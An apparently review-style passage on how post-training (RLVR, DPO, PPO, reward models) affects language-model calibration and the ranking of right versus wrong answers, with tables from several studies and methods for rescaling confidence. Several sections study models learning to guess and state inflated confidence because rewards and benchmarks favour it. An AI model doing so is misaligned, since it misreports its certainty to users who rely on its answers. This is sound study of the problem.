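The loss argument explains why calibration can fail after the training objective changes, but not why the result is usually overconfidence. A simple example shows why. Suppose answer A is right on 60% of a large set of questions and answer B is right on the other 40%, and the model has no information that distinguishes the two groups. The table compares the average next-token loss with the average reward when a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing.

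| Probability the model gives A | Next-token loss | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.673 | 0.52 |
| 80% | 0.778 | 0.56 |
| 100% | Infinite | 0.60 |

The loss is lowest at 60%, the calibrated value, but the reward keeps rising up to 100%, where every sample gives the same answer and 40% of those answers are wrong. Training for reward therefore favors overconfidence even when the grader makes no mistakes, because always giving the more likely answer gets more reward than giving each answer as often as it is likely to be right.

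In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect during RLVR. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO, without its extended reasoning mode, and tested it on AIME24, a set of competition problems, with eight samples per problem. Mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, while the variance of the scores fell from 0.006 to about 0.001 (a fall in standard deviation from roughly 0.08 to 0.03).

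ECE can fall during reinforcement learning just because accuracy improves, so Ma and colleagues also use a version that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The increase was half the rise in mean confidence, probably because the model also became more accurate.

It isn't entirely clear which readout these figures describe. The paper defines its token-based confidence as the product of all the token probabilities in a response. But a 1,000-token solution would need an average token probability of about 0.9999 to reach a confidence of 0.88, which seems too high. The figures may instead cover only part of the response or use an average over tokens. The direction of the change is clear, but the values can't be reliably compared with those of another study.

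Ma and colleagues also argue theoretically that, without a term that rewards varied output, every optimal model puts all its probability on one correct solution. This claim is too strong, because a model that divides its probability between two correct solutions earns the same reward. But an optimal model never gives a wrong answer to a training question, so all its samples give the same answer. They also argue that such extreme probabilities carry over to slightly different questions, where the same answer may be wrong. This second claim is plausible and fits their measurements, but they don't test it separately.

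*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows open Mistral and LLaMA lineages from the base model through SFT and DPO to RLVR, and reports that first-token probabilities became sharper at every step. DPO and RLVR increased the number of confident errors by up to 13.7 times. Using the first token avoids a bias in scores for whole responses, since chat models write longer answers than base models do.

The figure of 13.7 is less informative about calibration than it looks. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, and sharpening raises the number given with high confidence from 5 to 68. That is nearly a fourteenfold increase, but many correct answers will also have crossed the confidence threshold. To know whether high confidence became less trustworthy, we would need the error rate among all high-confidence answers.

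### Reward models that prefer high confidence

Reward models can also raise confidence by giving higher rewards to responses that sound certain. To test this for stated confidence, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each. High confidence scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low ones were from 0 to 3.

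When the two responses differed only in this line, the reward models consistently preferred the one with high confidence, even for responses that people had rejected. When the researchers gave the better response low confidence and the worse one high confidence, the reward models preferred the worse response much more often than they had without the confidence scores. The two main models tested were an ordinary reward model and a model trained with DPO, whose probabilities also imply a preference between responses.

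Leng and colleagues also compared language models before and after preference training on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. They asked the models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The SFT models used a fairly wide range of scores, while the models trained with DPO or PPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm often used for RLHF) mostly gave scores near 10.

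Higher stated confidence didn't always mean a higher expected calibration error (ECE). The researchers trained Llama3-8B with PPO and tested it on six question sets, with and without chain-of-thought reasoning. They conclude that PPO worsened calibration, but ECE fell in nine of the twelve comparisons. The table shows three of them. Its last column is the sum of ECE and accuracy, which equals mean confidence if a model is overconfident in every confidence bin.

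| Test | Stage | Accuracy | ECE | Implied mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, with reasoning | SFT | 54.8% | 0.437 | 98.5% |
| | PPO | 73.9% | 0.257 | 99.6% |
| CommonsenseQA, direct answer | SFT | 71.8% | 0.208 | 92.6% |
| | PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 93.7% |
| TruthfulQA, with reasoning | SFT | 41.7% | 0.444 | 86.1% |
| | PPO | 41.1% | 0.473 | 88.4% |

By this calculation, mean confidence rose in all twelve comparisons, usually by one or two points. ECE fell wherever accuracy rose by more than confidence did. On GSM8K, the model's confidence rose slightly, but its accuracy rose by 19 points, which removed part of its overconfidence. Mistral-7B gained little accuracy, and its ECE rose in five of the six tests without reasoning, though never by more than 0.02.

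The clearest evidence that the reward model's bias toward high confidence scores matters comes from another training run by Leng and colleagues. Ordinary PPO training didn't ask for confidence scores, so the reward model had none to reward. When the researchers added such requests to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the same reward model, Llama3-8B's ECE on CommonsenseQA rose to 0.222, higher than before PPO. Its accuracy was 77.5%, which implies a mean confidence close to 100%. On TruthfulQA without reasoning, the implied confidence was 99%, compared with 89% after ordinary PPO. The researchers also designed reward models without this bias.

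The chat format may add to the effect. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute part of instruction-tuned models' miscalibration to this format, because the models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own. Comparing a base model tested on plain text with a post-trained model tested in a conversation therefore changes both the format and the training.

### Grading that rewards guessing

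*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers also encourage overconfidence through the benchmarks they use. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore tend to outscore one that knows the same facts but admits when it is unsure. Developers who train and select models for high scores will tend to end up with models that guess.

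In one example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The model should have declined, but its uncertainty was still easy to detect because no two answers agreed. Guessing makes each answer look more certain to a reader without necessarily changing a confidence score based on several samples.

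In this part of the paper, Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and don't run an experiment to isolate their effect on calibration. The argument applies most directly to RLVR, where the usual reward follows the same rule as the benchmarks. It doesn't imply that post-training makes models less truthful overall, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF and DPO reduce false statements, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

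Some loss of calibration may even be a side effect of making models more truthful. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) suggests that post-training reduces false statements partly at the expense of calibration. This concerns the probabilities a model gives to whole pieces of text. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit on how often a base model generates errors:

error rate ≥ 2 × (classification error) − V/E − δ

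The classification error is how often the model's probabilities misclassify statements in an equal mixture of true and false ones. V is the number of valid statements and E the number of possible errors, so for one person's birthday V/E is about 1/364. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to its most likely statements and how often those statements occur in the training text.

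If birthdays are missing from the training data, the model can't tell true ones from false ones, and its classification error can be close to one half. The limit is then close to 1 − δ, so a well-calibrated model that writes about such birthdays will get nearly all of them wrong. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is very high because its training text seldom contains that reply. Worse calibration of this kind can therefore come with fewer errors. This trade-off gives no reason to expect a confidence score for the answers a model does give to become less accurate.

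### Probability that collapses onto one option

Müller and colleagues extended the GPT-4 comparison to open models in their 2026 benchmark of scientific questions. They tested base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models from five developers on four multiple-choice sets, ranging from MMLU to the expert questions in GPQA. The models had to answer with a single letter, and the researchers used the probability of that letter as the confidence score.

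Instruction tuning increased ECE in most model families. Many of the tuned models gave nearly all their probability to one answer letter on almost every question, whether the answer was right or wrong. Mistral's models were an exception. ECE was also much higher on multi-step reasoning tasks than on factual ones. Confidence near 100% produces a larger calibration error when accuracy is lower.

Reasoning models differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning, and their letter probabilities became concentrated on a single option, as in instruction-tuned models. The reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 was longer and covered several options. Their letter probabilities stayed spread out and were about as well calibrated as those of the base models, or better. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but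 they had no access to the training details and describe all their findings as observational. The results still show that extensive post-training doesn't necessarily make letter probabilities less well calibrated.

The probability a model gives an answer letter after reasoning also measures something different from the probability it gives without reasoning. Suppose a model reasons through a question ten times, concludes "B" six times, and each time gives the letter it concluded a probability of 99%. That 99% mostly reflects how likely the model is to stick to the conclusion it has just written. Its uncertainty about the question shows in the disagreement between attempts, only six of which concluded "B".

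How confidence is measured can change which models look well calibrated. The gpt-oss models' probabilities for the answer letters had collapsed, but their stated confidence followed accuracy better than that of other models on GPQA and another difficult science set. Müller and colleagues found no relationship between stated confidence and accuracy for most instruction-tuned models.

Müller and colleagues found that sampling agreement was well calibrated in instruction-tuned and reasoning models, even after long reasoning. This seems to contradict Nakkiran and colleagues, who found that reasoning and post-training often make it less well calibrated. Differences in method could explain much of the disagreement. On multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues asked the model to judge each of the four options separately, so their scores include many wrong options that the model could easily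 reject. Nakkiran and colleagues used open-ended questions and scored only the model's most common answer to each.

One of the benchmark's summary measures, the correlation between each bin's confidence and its accuracy, is also lenient. If answers at 60%, 80% and 100% confidence are right 30%, 40% and 50% of the time, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the model is overconfident by 30 to 50 percentage points. The benchmark also doesn't compare sampling agreement before and after post-training, because base models couldn't handle the long-form tasks. Its results support using sampling agreement with post-trained models, but they don't show that sampling agreement is as well calibrated after post-training as before.

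Outsiders can't repeat the GPT-4 comparison on the newest commercial models, because developers rarely release the base versions and often restrict access to token probabilities. The best evidence on individual stages of post-training therefore comes from open models, most of them with about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

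## Does post-training make models worse at telling right answers from wrong?

Post-training doesn't consistently make models worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In before-and-after comparisons, AUROC has fallen, risen or barely changed, depending on the training method and the confidence score. Most of these comparisons use models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the effect is least certain for the largest models.

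A model's calibration can get worse without its ranking of answers by confidence getting worse. In the previous section's example, sharpening raised a model's confidence on two questions from 70% and 90% to 89% and 99.6%. The two answers stayed in the same order, so AUROC didn't change.

A model can also make more confident errors after post-training without getting worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In *The Alignment Paradox*, the base model Llama 3.1 8B gave a confidence of at least 95% on 6.8% of questions, and 4% of those answers were wrong. After SFT, DPO and RLVR, it gave that much confidence on 28% of questions, and 13% of those answers were wrong. High confidence had become less reliable, but about four times as many answers now met the threshold. The base model's most confident 28% of answers would probably also have contained a higher share of errors than its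 top 6.8%. A fair comparison would take the same share of answers from both models, or use AUROC, which covers every threshold.

### Miscalibrated probabilities that still rank answers

*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice question sets, with up to 6,000 questions from each. The models replied with only a letter, and the confidence score was the probability of that letter. All 14 models predate 2025, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

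Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, which could easily be chance). But AUROC rose with accuracy (the correlation was 0.83). The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 |
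| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

Plaut and colleagues used 20 graded questions to choose a probability threshold below which a model would decline to answer. This substantially improved scores under rules that deducted one or two points for each wrong answer.

They conclude that fine-tuning distorts the information about uncertainty but doesn't erase it. Their data support the claim that chat models still have this information, but they tested no base models, so they can't tell how much of it post-training removed. SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo had nearly the same accuracy, yet their AUROCs differed by 0.16. Post-training could be one reason for that gap, but the models also differ in many other ways.

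### Base models and their instruction-tuned versions

Comparing a base model with its own tuned version removes many of those differences. Cacioli's trivia test, described earlier, includes one such pair. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) includes two more. In that study, models wrote programs for 378 short Python tasks, and a program counted as right if it passed the task's tests. For all three pairs, the scores are computed from the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

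| Model and task | AUROC, base | AUROC, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, trivia | 0.847 | 0.833 |
| OpenCoder, programs | 0.523 | 0.509 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, programs | 0.439 | 0.565 |

The drops for Llama and OpenCoder are small enough to be chance; OpenCoder's 95% interval for the change runs from −0.091 to +0.065. DeepSeek-Coder's improvement is clearer, with an interval from +0.045 to +0.209. Instruction tuning also made both code models more confident in their failing programs, even though DeepSeek-Coder got better at ranking its programs. In OpenCoder, the average token probability of failing programs rose from 0.869 to 0.922, and that of passing programs rose by a similar amount.

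These code results provide little evidence about whether tuning can damage a good ranking, because neither base model had one. Average token probability is a weak score for programs, since most tokens in a faulty program can be ordinary. In one of Rathnasuriya and Yang's examples, the task required comparing every pair of elements in a list. CodeLlama wrote one program that did so and another that compared only neighboring elements, and the two had similar average token probabilities.

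*The Alignment Paradox* reports a much larger loss. AUROC for a score based on how closely repeated samples agree in meaning was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for instruction-tuned ones. But these figures come from an analysis of errors made with at least 95% confidence. Selecting confident answers leaves mostly those on which the samples agree, which makes it hard to separate right from wrong by agreement. The paper's tables also conflict on accuracy. One shows Mistral-7B falling from 52% to 42% after instruction tuning, while another shows it gaining about 10 points on one of the same two question sets and 15 on the other. The drop to 0.51 is therefore weak evidence about ordinary answers.

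### Training one model in three ways

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct separately with SFT, GRPO and DPO, using the same training questions for 1,600 steps each. They tested the trained models on seven tasks. For four tasks, including multiple-choice questions and sorting news articles, the confidence score was the probability of the chosen label. For the other three, school math problems and two versions of TriviaQA, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and divided the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The last two columns of the table give the average AUROC for each kind of score.

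| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC, all tasks | AUROC, label probability | AUROC, "Yes" probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 | 0.795 | 0.822 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 | 0.857 | 0.910 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 | 0.778 | 0.851 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 | 0.791 | 0.777 |

SFT improved AUROC on every task. GRPO left average AUROC almost unchanged. It slightly worsened the ranking by label probability but improved the ranking by "Yes" probability. ECE fell under both GRPO and DPO, which Xie and colleagues attribute to higher accuracy. The figures therefore only partly support their claim that both methods made confidence less reliable.

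DPO lowered average AUROC, but almost all the drop came from the math problems, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. The average over the other six tasks went from 0.812 to 0.811. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, and for the math problems the worse response was an empty string. Such pairs can't teach a model to prefer a correct solution to a plausible wrong one, so the result may not apply to DPO with ordinary preference data.

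Another limitation is that the starting model's developers had already trained it with reinforcement learning, so the comparison measures only the effect of more reinforcement learning. If the first round had damaged the ranking, the starting AUROC of 0.806 would already include the damage.

The SFT result is good evidence that further training can improve a model's ranking after reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that ordinary SFT would. The training questions came from the same seven benchmarks as the test questions, and in some examples the model had to judge whether its own math and trivia answers were right. GRPO and DPO used these examples too, but only SFT trained the model to match how often each verdict was correct. GRPO rewarded correct verdicts, which favors overconfidence.

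Even extreme overconfidence left much of the ranking intact. BoolQ, one of the seven tasks, asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. Xie and colleagues sorted the starting model's answers into ten equal groups by confidence. Average confidence rounded to 1.000 in each of the top nine groups, but accuracy rose from 65% in the lowest of those nine to almost 100% in the highest. The scores ranked these answers well, but the differences between them were too small to show in three decimal places, so rounding the scores to whole percentages would lose most of that information.

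Such scores are also harder to use. In another experiment, a system looked up documents whenever the model's confidence in a trivia answer was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up from 25% to only 31% with the starting model, but from 1.6% to 83.5% after SFT. The starting model's ranking was still useful, since looking up the 21.5% of questions it was least confident about raised accuracy by 7.9 percentage points, compared with 8.3 points for 19.4% of questions after SFT.

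### Confidence in a problem and confidence in a solution

Reinforcement learning can make one confidence score worse while making another more useful. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. The SFT version learned from a stronger model's correct solutions. The reinforcement learning version used GRPO with a reward for correct final answers. The third version used on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the stronger model's next-token probabilities.

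The study computed confidence by averaging the negative log probabilities of the 20 most likely next tokens. This score is high when one token is very likely and the others are very unlikely. It measures how predictable the next token is and does not directly measure whether an answer is correct.

Li and colleagues first computed the score just before the model began its solution. They tested whether it was higher for problems the model could solve, meaning those where the most common answer among its samples was right. They then generated 256 solutions per problem and chose an answer both by a majority vote among all 256 and by a vote among the 10% with the highest average confidence. The figures are averages over four sets of competition and other mathematics problems.

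| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, majority vote | Accuracy, vote among top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence before reasoning had an AUROC of 0.320, well below the 0.5 expected from random scores. But its confidence in its finished solutions was the most useful of the four versions' for choosing answers, raising accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%. In the SFT and distilled versions, keeping only the most confident solutions lowered accuracy.

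Both results can be true. The score before reasoning depends only on the prompt, so it can be used to compare problems but not to choose between the 256 solutions to one problem, which all share the same score. The vote compares solutions to the same problem, so it doesn't matter whether confidence is generally higher on hard problems than on easy ones.

For example, a model can rank two problems in the wrong order and still choose the right answer to the harder one. Suppose that before reasoning it gives the easy problem a score of 5 and the hard one a score of 6. It then writes ten solutions to the hard problem. Five conclude "12", four conclude "15", which is correct, and one concludes "20". A majority vote among all ten picks "12", but if the three most confident solutions conclude "15", "15" and "12", a vote among those three picks "15".

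A score with an AUROC of 0.320 is still informative, because reversing its order would give 0.680, higher than any other version's figure in the table. The effect is clearest on MATH500, where AUROC fell from 0.613 to 0.255. That set has 500 problems, while the other three have only 30 or 40 each, so their figures are much less precise. Reinforcement learning seems to have reversed the relationship between this score and difficulty instead of removing it. This may be because the trained model opens its solutions to hard problems with a more standard phrase, but the study doesn't test this. A user would need graded answers to discover that the order was reversed.

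Most of the average improvement in choosing answers came from the two smallest sets, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which have 30 problems each. Accuracy rose by 3.5 points on MATH500 and not at all on AMC 2023. Taking the answer of the single most confident solution gave an average accuracy of 56.9%, slightly worse than the majority vote. The results indicate that confidence became more useful for comparing solutions after reinforcement learning, but an improvement in voting can't be converted into an AUROC.

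How well confidence separated right solutions from wrong ones also depended on the position in the solution. After reinforcement learning, confidence was nearly the same for both at the start and differed only later. After on-policy distillation, confidence was informative early on, but towards the end it was higher for wrong solutions than for right ones. The SFT version kept a steadier gap throughout, which made it suitable for stopping bad solutions partway through. When Li and colleagues stopped its low-confidence solutions early, token use fell to 30% and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 18.8% to 26.9%.

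### Recovering confidence from the base model

If a base model's probabilities are better calibrated, a developer can use them to score the post-trained model's answers. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this in two ways. In the simpler one, the post-trained model writes an answer, and the base model reads the question and answer. The confidence score is the average probability the base model gives to the answer's tokens.

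This requires running a second model, so the researchers also trained a linear projection. This single layer converts the post-trained model's last activations into approximations of the base model's, which the base model's output layer then turns into token probabilities. Training the projection requires questions and the model's answers, but the answers don't need to be graded. The table shows ECE on TriviaQA for three successive checkpoints of Olmo 2 7B.

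| Last training stage | Own token probabilities | Stated confidence | Projection to the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.163 | 0.300 | 0.058 |
| DPO | 0.196 | 0.227 | 0.027 |
| RLVR | 0.212 | 0.205 | 0.031 |

The model's own token probabilities became less well calibrated at each stage, while its stated confidence became better calibrated. The projection gave a low ECE throughout, so the activations still contained enough information to approximate the base model's probabilities. Miao and Ungar found that confidence directions taken from base models could still change the stated confidence of their instruction-tuned versions.

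ECE can't show whether the projection improved the ranking or only lowered the scores. Tan and colleagues also report that the projection raised accuracy among answers above fixed confidence thresholds, but this measure has the same weakness. Lowering every score leaves fewer answers above the threshold, and those that remain are more often right even if the ranking hasn't changed.

Brier scores give a better indication. The table compares the post-trained models' own token probabilities on TriviaQA, the same probabilities after temperature scaling fitted to graded answers, and the base model's probabilities for the same answers.

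| Model | Own probabilities | After temperature scaling | Base model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.209 | 0.170 | 0.172 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.312 | 0.185 | 0.179 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.247 | 0.194 | 0.195 |

Temperature scaling usually does little to improve a ranking, but it gave almost the same Brier scores as switching to the base model. The main problem with the post-trained models' probabilities on these trivia questions was therefore their scale. They seem to have ranked answers about as well as the base models' probabilities did.

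The results on MMLU are less reassuring. There, Tan and colleagues also tested a method that chooses a temperature by matching the post-trained model's probabilities to the base model's. For Llama 3.1 8B, this method had a Brier score of 0.180 and an ECE of 0.047, compared with 0.147 and 0.038 for the base model's own probabilities. Because the ECEs are close, most of the difference in Brier score probably comes from the base model separating right and wrong answers better.

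Post-training may have damaged the ranking here, but the base model could improve the ranking as a second opinion even if post-training had done no harm. If the post-trained model chooses B and the base model prefers C, the base model gives B a low probability, and the disagreement is a sign that B may be wrong.

### When training changes the errors

As the comparison of Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 showed, AUROC can change because a model makes different errors. Suppose a base model answers 1,000 questions and gets 400 wrong. Half of these errors score below every right answer, and the other half score like right answers, so AUROC is 0.75. Post-training then corrects 150 errors, and the newly right answers score like the other right ones.

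| | Obvious errors | Hidden errors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 200 | 200 | 0.75 |
| After correcting 150 obvious errors | 50 | 200 | 0.60 |
| After correcting 150 hidden errors | 200 | 50 | 0.90 |

Each remaining error keeps the same score in all three rows. In the second row, AUROC is lower even though the model is more accurate and makes no more hidden errors than before. The new model's AUROC is enough for a user who only wants to know how well its scores work, but a researcher can't use it as it stands to determine whether training damaged the model's judgment.

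This problem affects nearly all the comparisons above, because post-training usually changes accuracy. It is smallest where accuracy hardly changed. On TriviaQA without documents, SFT raised Qwen3-4B's AUROC from 0.829 to 0.908 while accuracy fell from 54.2% to 52.5%. Fewer errors can't explain that gain, although the model could still have got some different questions wrong after SFT.

One remedy is to compare the two models only on questions where they give the same answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) does this for part of its comparison of base and instruction-tuned models in three families, and finds that tuning raised confidence without a corresponding gain in accuracy. This restriction would also make AUROC figures easier to compare, since both models would have the same right and wrong answers, but it leaves out every question on which training changed the answer.

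Another remedy is to have both models judge a fixed set of answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for P(True) on all four options of each MMLU question, so a quarter of the answers were right for every model. They tested the tuned models with both the base model's plain-text prompt and the usual chat format. A model that gave every option 25% would be perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.1875. The table gives Brier scores for the three largest models in the study.

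| Model | Base | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.099 | 0.103 | 0.183 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.142 | 0.183 | 0.190 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.180 | 0.237 | 0.317 |

Instruction tuning raised Llama 3.1 70B's Brier score only slightly when the prompt stayed the same. The rise in its ECE from 0.027 to 0.074 is enough to explain that increase, so there is no sign that tuning made the model worse at separating true options from false ones. This evidence comes from a much larger model than those in most of the AUROC comparisons, but it is only indirect evidence about ranking. It also covers all the options, and a model could separate those well while failing to recognize its own errors.

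The base version of Gemma 3 27B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.043, but its Brier score was close to 0.1875, the score for giving every option the same probability. Its P(True) was well calibrated but gave users very little information about which options were right. The tuned version had a much higher Brier score, but this doesn't show that it ranked the options worse, because overconfidence can raise the score well above 0.1875 even if the ranking improves.

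### Scores that suit one kind of model better

Base and post-trained models also respond differently to the same request. When asked whether an answer is correct, a base model may continue with something other than "True" or "False", especially if the prompt contains no examples. A low AUROC for its P(True) may then be due more to the prompt format than to a poor ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

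Xie and colleagues show that changing only how confidence is calculated can substantially change a model's score. Suppose that for one answer, a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.50 and "No" 0.01, with the rest on other ways to begin a reply. The raw probability of "Yes" is 0.50, but its share of the total for "Yes" and "No" is 0.98. For another answer, "Yes" has 0.60 and "No" has 0.40, so both calculations give 0.60, and the two calculations rank the answers in opposite orders. Switching from raw probabilities to shares of the allowed options raised Gemma 3 4B's average AUROC from 0.54 to 0.75, a larger change than any of the three training methods produced in Qwen3-4B. The switch made almost no difference for GLM-4 9B.

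Sampling agreement can put post-trained models at a disadvantage because their samples vary less. Take the two questions from the start of this section, on which a base model gives its preferred answers probabilities of 70% and 90%. If we draw ten samples per question, the chance that both sets are unanimous, so that the questions tie, is 1%. After sharpening raises the probabilities to 89% and 99.6%, it is 31%. If the first answer is wrong and the second is right, answer-token probability still ranks them correctly, but sampling agreement often ties them. The same training can therefore lower the AUROC of sampling agreement while leaving that of answer-token probability unchanged.

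The prompt format can matter more than the training. For Llama 3.1 70B, the chat format worsened the Brier score of P(True) about 20 times as much as instruction tuning did, although the chat format slightly improved the score in the smallest Llama and Qwen models.

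## Can training improve a model's judgement of its own answers?

Training can improve both the scale of a model's confidence and its ranking of answers, but the scale is much easier to fix. A few dozen graded answers can be enough to remove most of a model's overconfidence. Improving the ranking usually takes training on thousands of questions, and the gain may be small or absent in subjects far from the training data.

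### Rescaling confidence

The simplest fix adjusts the confidence scores without retraining the model. A developer grades a sample of answers, finds how often answers at each confidence were right, and adjusts later scores to match. Isotonic regression does this with the non-decreasing function that best fits the grades. If answers at a higher confidence were right less often than answers at a lower one, both groups get the same new score. For the ten answers used in earlier sections, isotonic regression turns 70, 80, 85, 90 and 95% into 0, 50, 50, 67 and 100%. The answers at 80% and 85% are now tied, but no pair has reversed order, and AUROC is still 0.79.

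Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, applied isotonic regression to five models' stated confidence on SimpleQA, using 1,000 questions to fit the function and another 1,000 to test it. Besides ECE, they computed a decision score based on users who accept an answer only if its confidence is at least some threshold t. An accepted right answer earns 1 point, an accepted wrong one costs t/(1 − t) points, and a rejected answer earns nothing. At a threshold of 90%, one accepted error cancels out nine right answers. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, an answer with confidence s earns

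s if it is right, and s + ln(1 − s) if it is wrong.

A wrong answer loses 0.19 points at 50% confidence and 3.6 points at 99%. If an answer given with confidence s has probability p of being right, its expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s), which is highest when s equals p.

The last column of the table gives this formula's result for a model whose confidence in every answer equals its overall accuracy on SimpleQA.

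| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Decision score before | Decision score after | Same confidence for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.886 | 0.036 | −3.86 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.642 | 0.060 | −0.66 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 0.607 | 0.017 | −0.88 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.681 | 0.015 | −2.97 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Phi-4 | 0.841 | 0.018 | −3.63 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

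Rescaling almost eliminated the calibration error, but the decision score rose only to about zero, the score a user would get by rejecting every answer. Rescaling usefully stopped users from accepting many wrong answers, but it did almost nothing to help them find the right ones. Llama 3.3 answered 19.4% of the questions correctly, so with a perfect ranking it could have scored 0.194 instead of 0.024.

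Isotonic regression adjusts confidence scores without reordering the answers, and the original order was only slightly better than random. Llama 3.3's area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, was 0.75, compared with 0.81 for answers in random order. The same adjustment would be more useful for a model that ranked its answers better, because a user could safely accept its most confident answers.

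Rescaling needs few graded answers. With 50, GPT-oss-120B's ECE fell from 0.642 to 0.063, about as low as with 1,000. With ten, it fell only to 0.239. At an accuracy of 12%, a sample of 50 has about six right answers, which is enough to show that the model is far too confident but too few to show much about which of its answers are better than others.

Changing the prompt can also partly correct the scale of a model's confidence, without any grading. When Wu and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 for three candidate answers with probabilities adding up to 1, its decision score rose from −2.97 to −0.25. The area under its risk-coverage curve barely changed, so the new prompt again mostly changed the scale.

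### Fine-tuning on the model's own answers

To improve the ranking, training has to change which answers get high confidence. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) tried this with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*. They sampled several answers to each training question and measured how often the most common one came up. They then used graded answers to convert this agreement into a confidence score. For example, if answers with 80% agreement were right 60% of the time, the target confidence was 60%. They fine-tuned each model to give its most common answer with the target confidence, so that it could produce a similar score from a single sample.

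Training a separate GPT-4.1-mini model on each question set raised AUROC on new questions from the same set from 0.52 to 0.68 for MMLU-Pro, from 0.53 to 0.76 for GSM8K and from 0.75 to 0.83 for TriviaQA. Accuracy hardly changed, so the gains didn't come from correcting the most confident errors. The starting point on GSM8K was unusual, though. An ECE of 0.75 before training means that the model got most of these school math problems wrong, presumably because it had to answer without showing its work.

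The table shows results on three sets that weren't used in training: common misconceptions, medical questions and legal questions. For these tests, the researchers trained on all three original sets together.

| Test questions | AUROC before | AUROC, confidence training | AUROC, confidence and comparison training | ECE before | ECE, confidence training | ECE, confidence and comparison training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
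| TruthfulQA | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| MetaMedQA | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| LegalBench | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The ranking improved on all three datasets, although the first gain on LegalBench wasn't statistically significant. On TruthfulQA, AUROC and ECE both rose, so a model can get better at ranking its answers in a new subject while its confidence scores become less well calibrated there.

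Comparison training uses a second task, in which the model sees two questions and picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly. If the model answers exactly one of them correctly, it should pick that one. The share of such pairs where it does can be compared directly with AUROC, since both are 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect performance.

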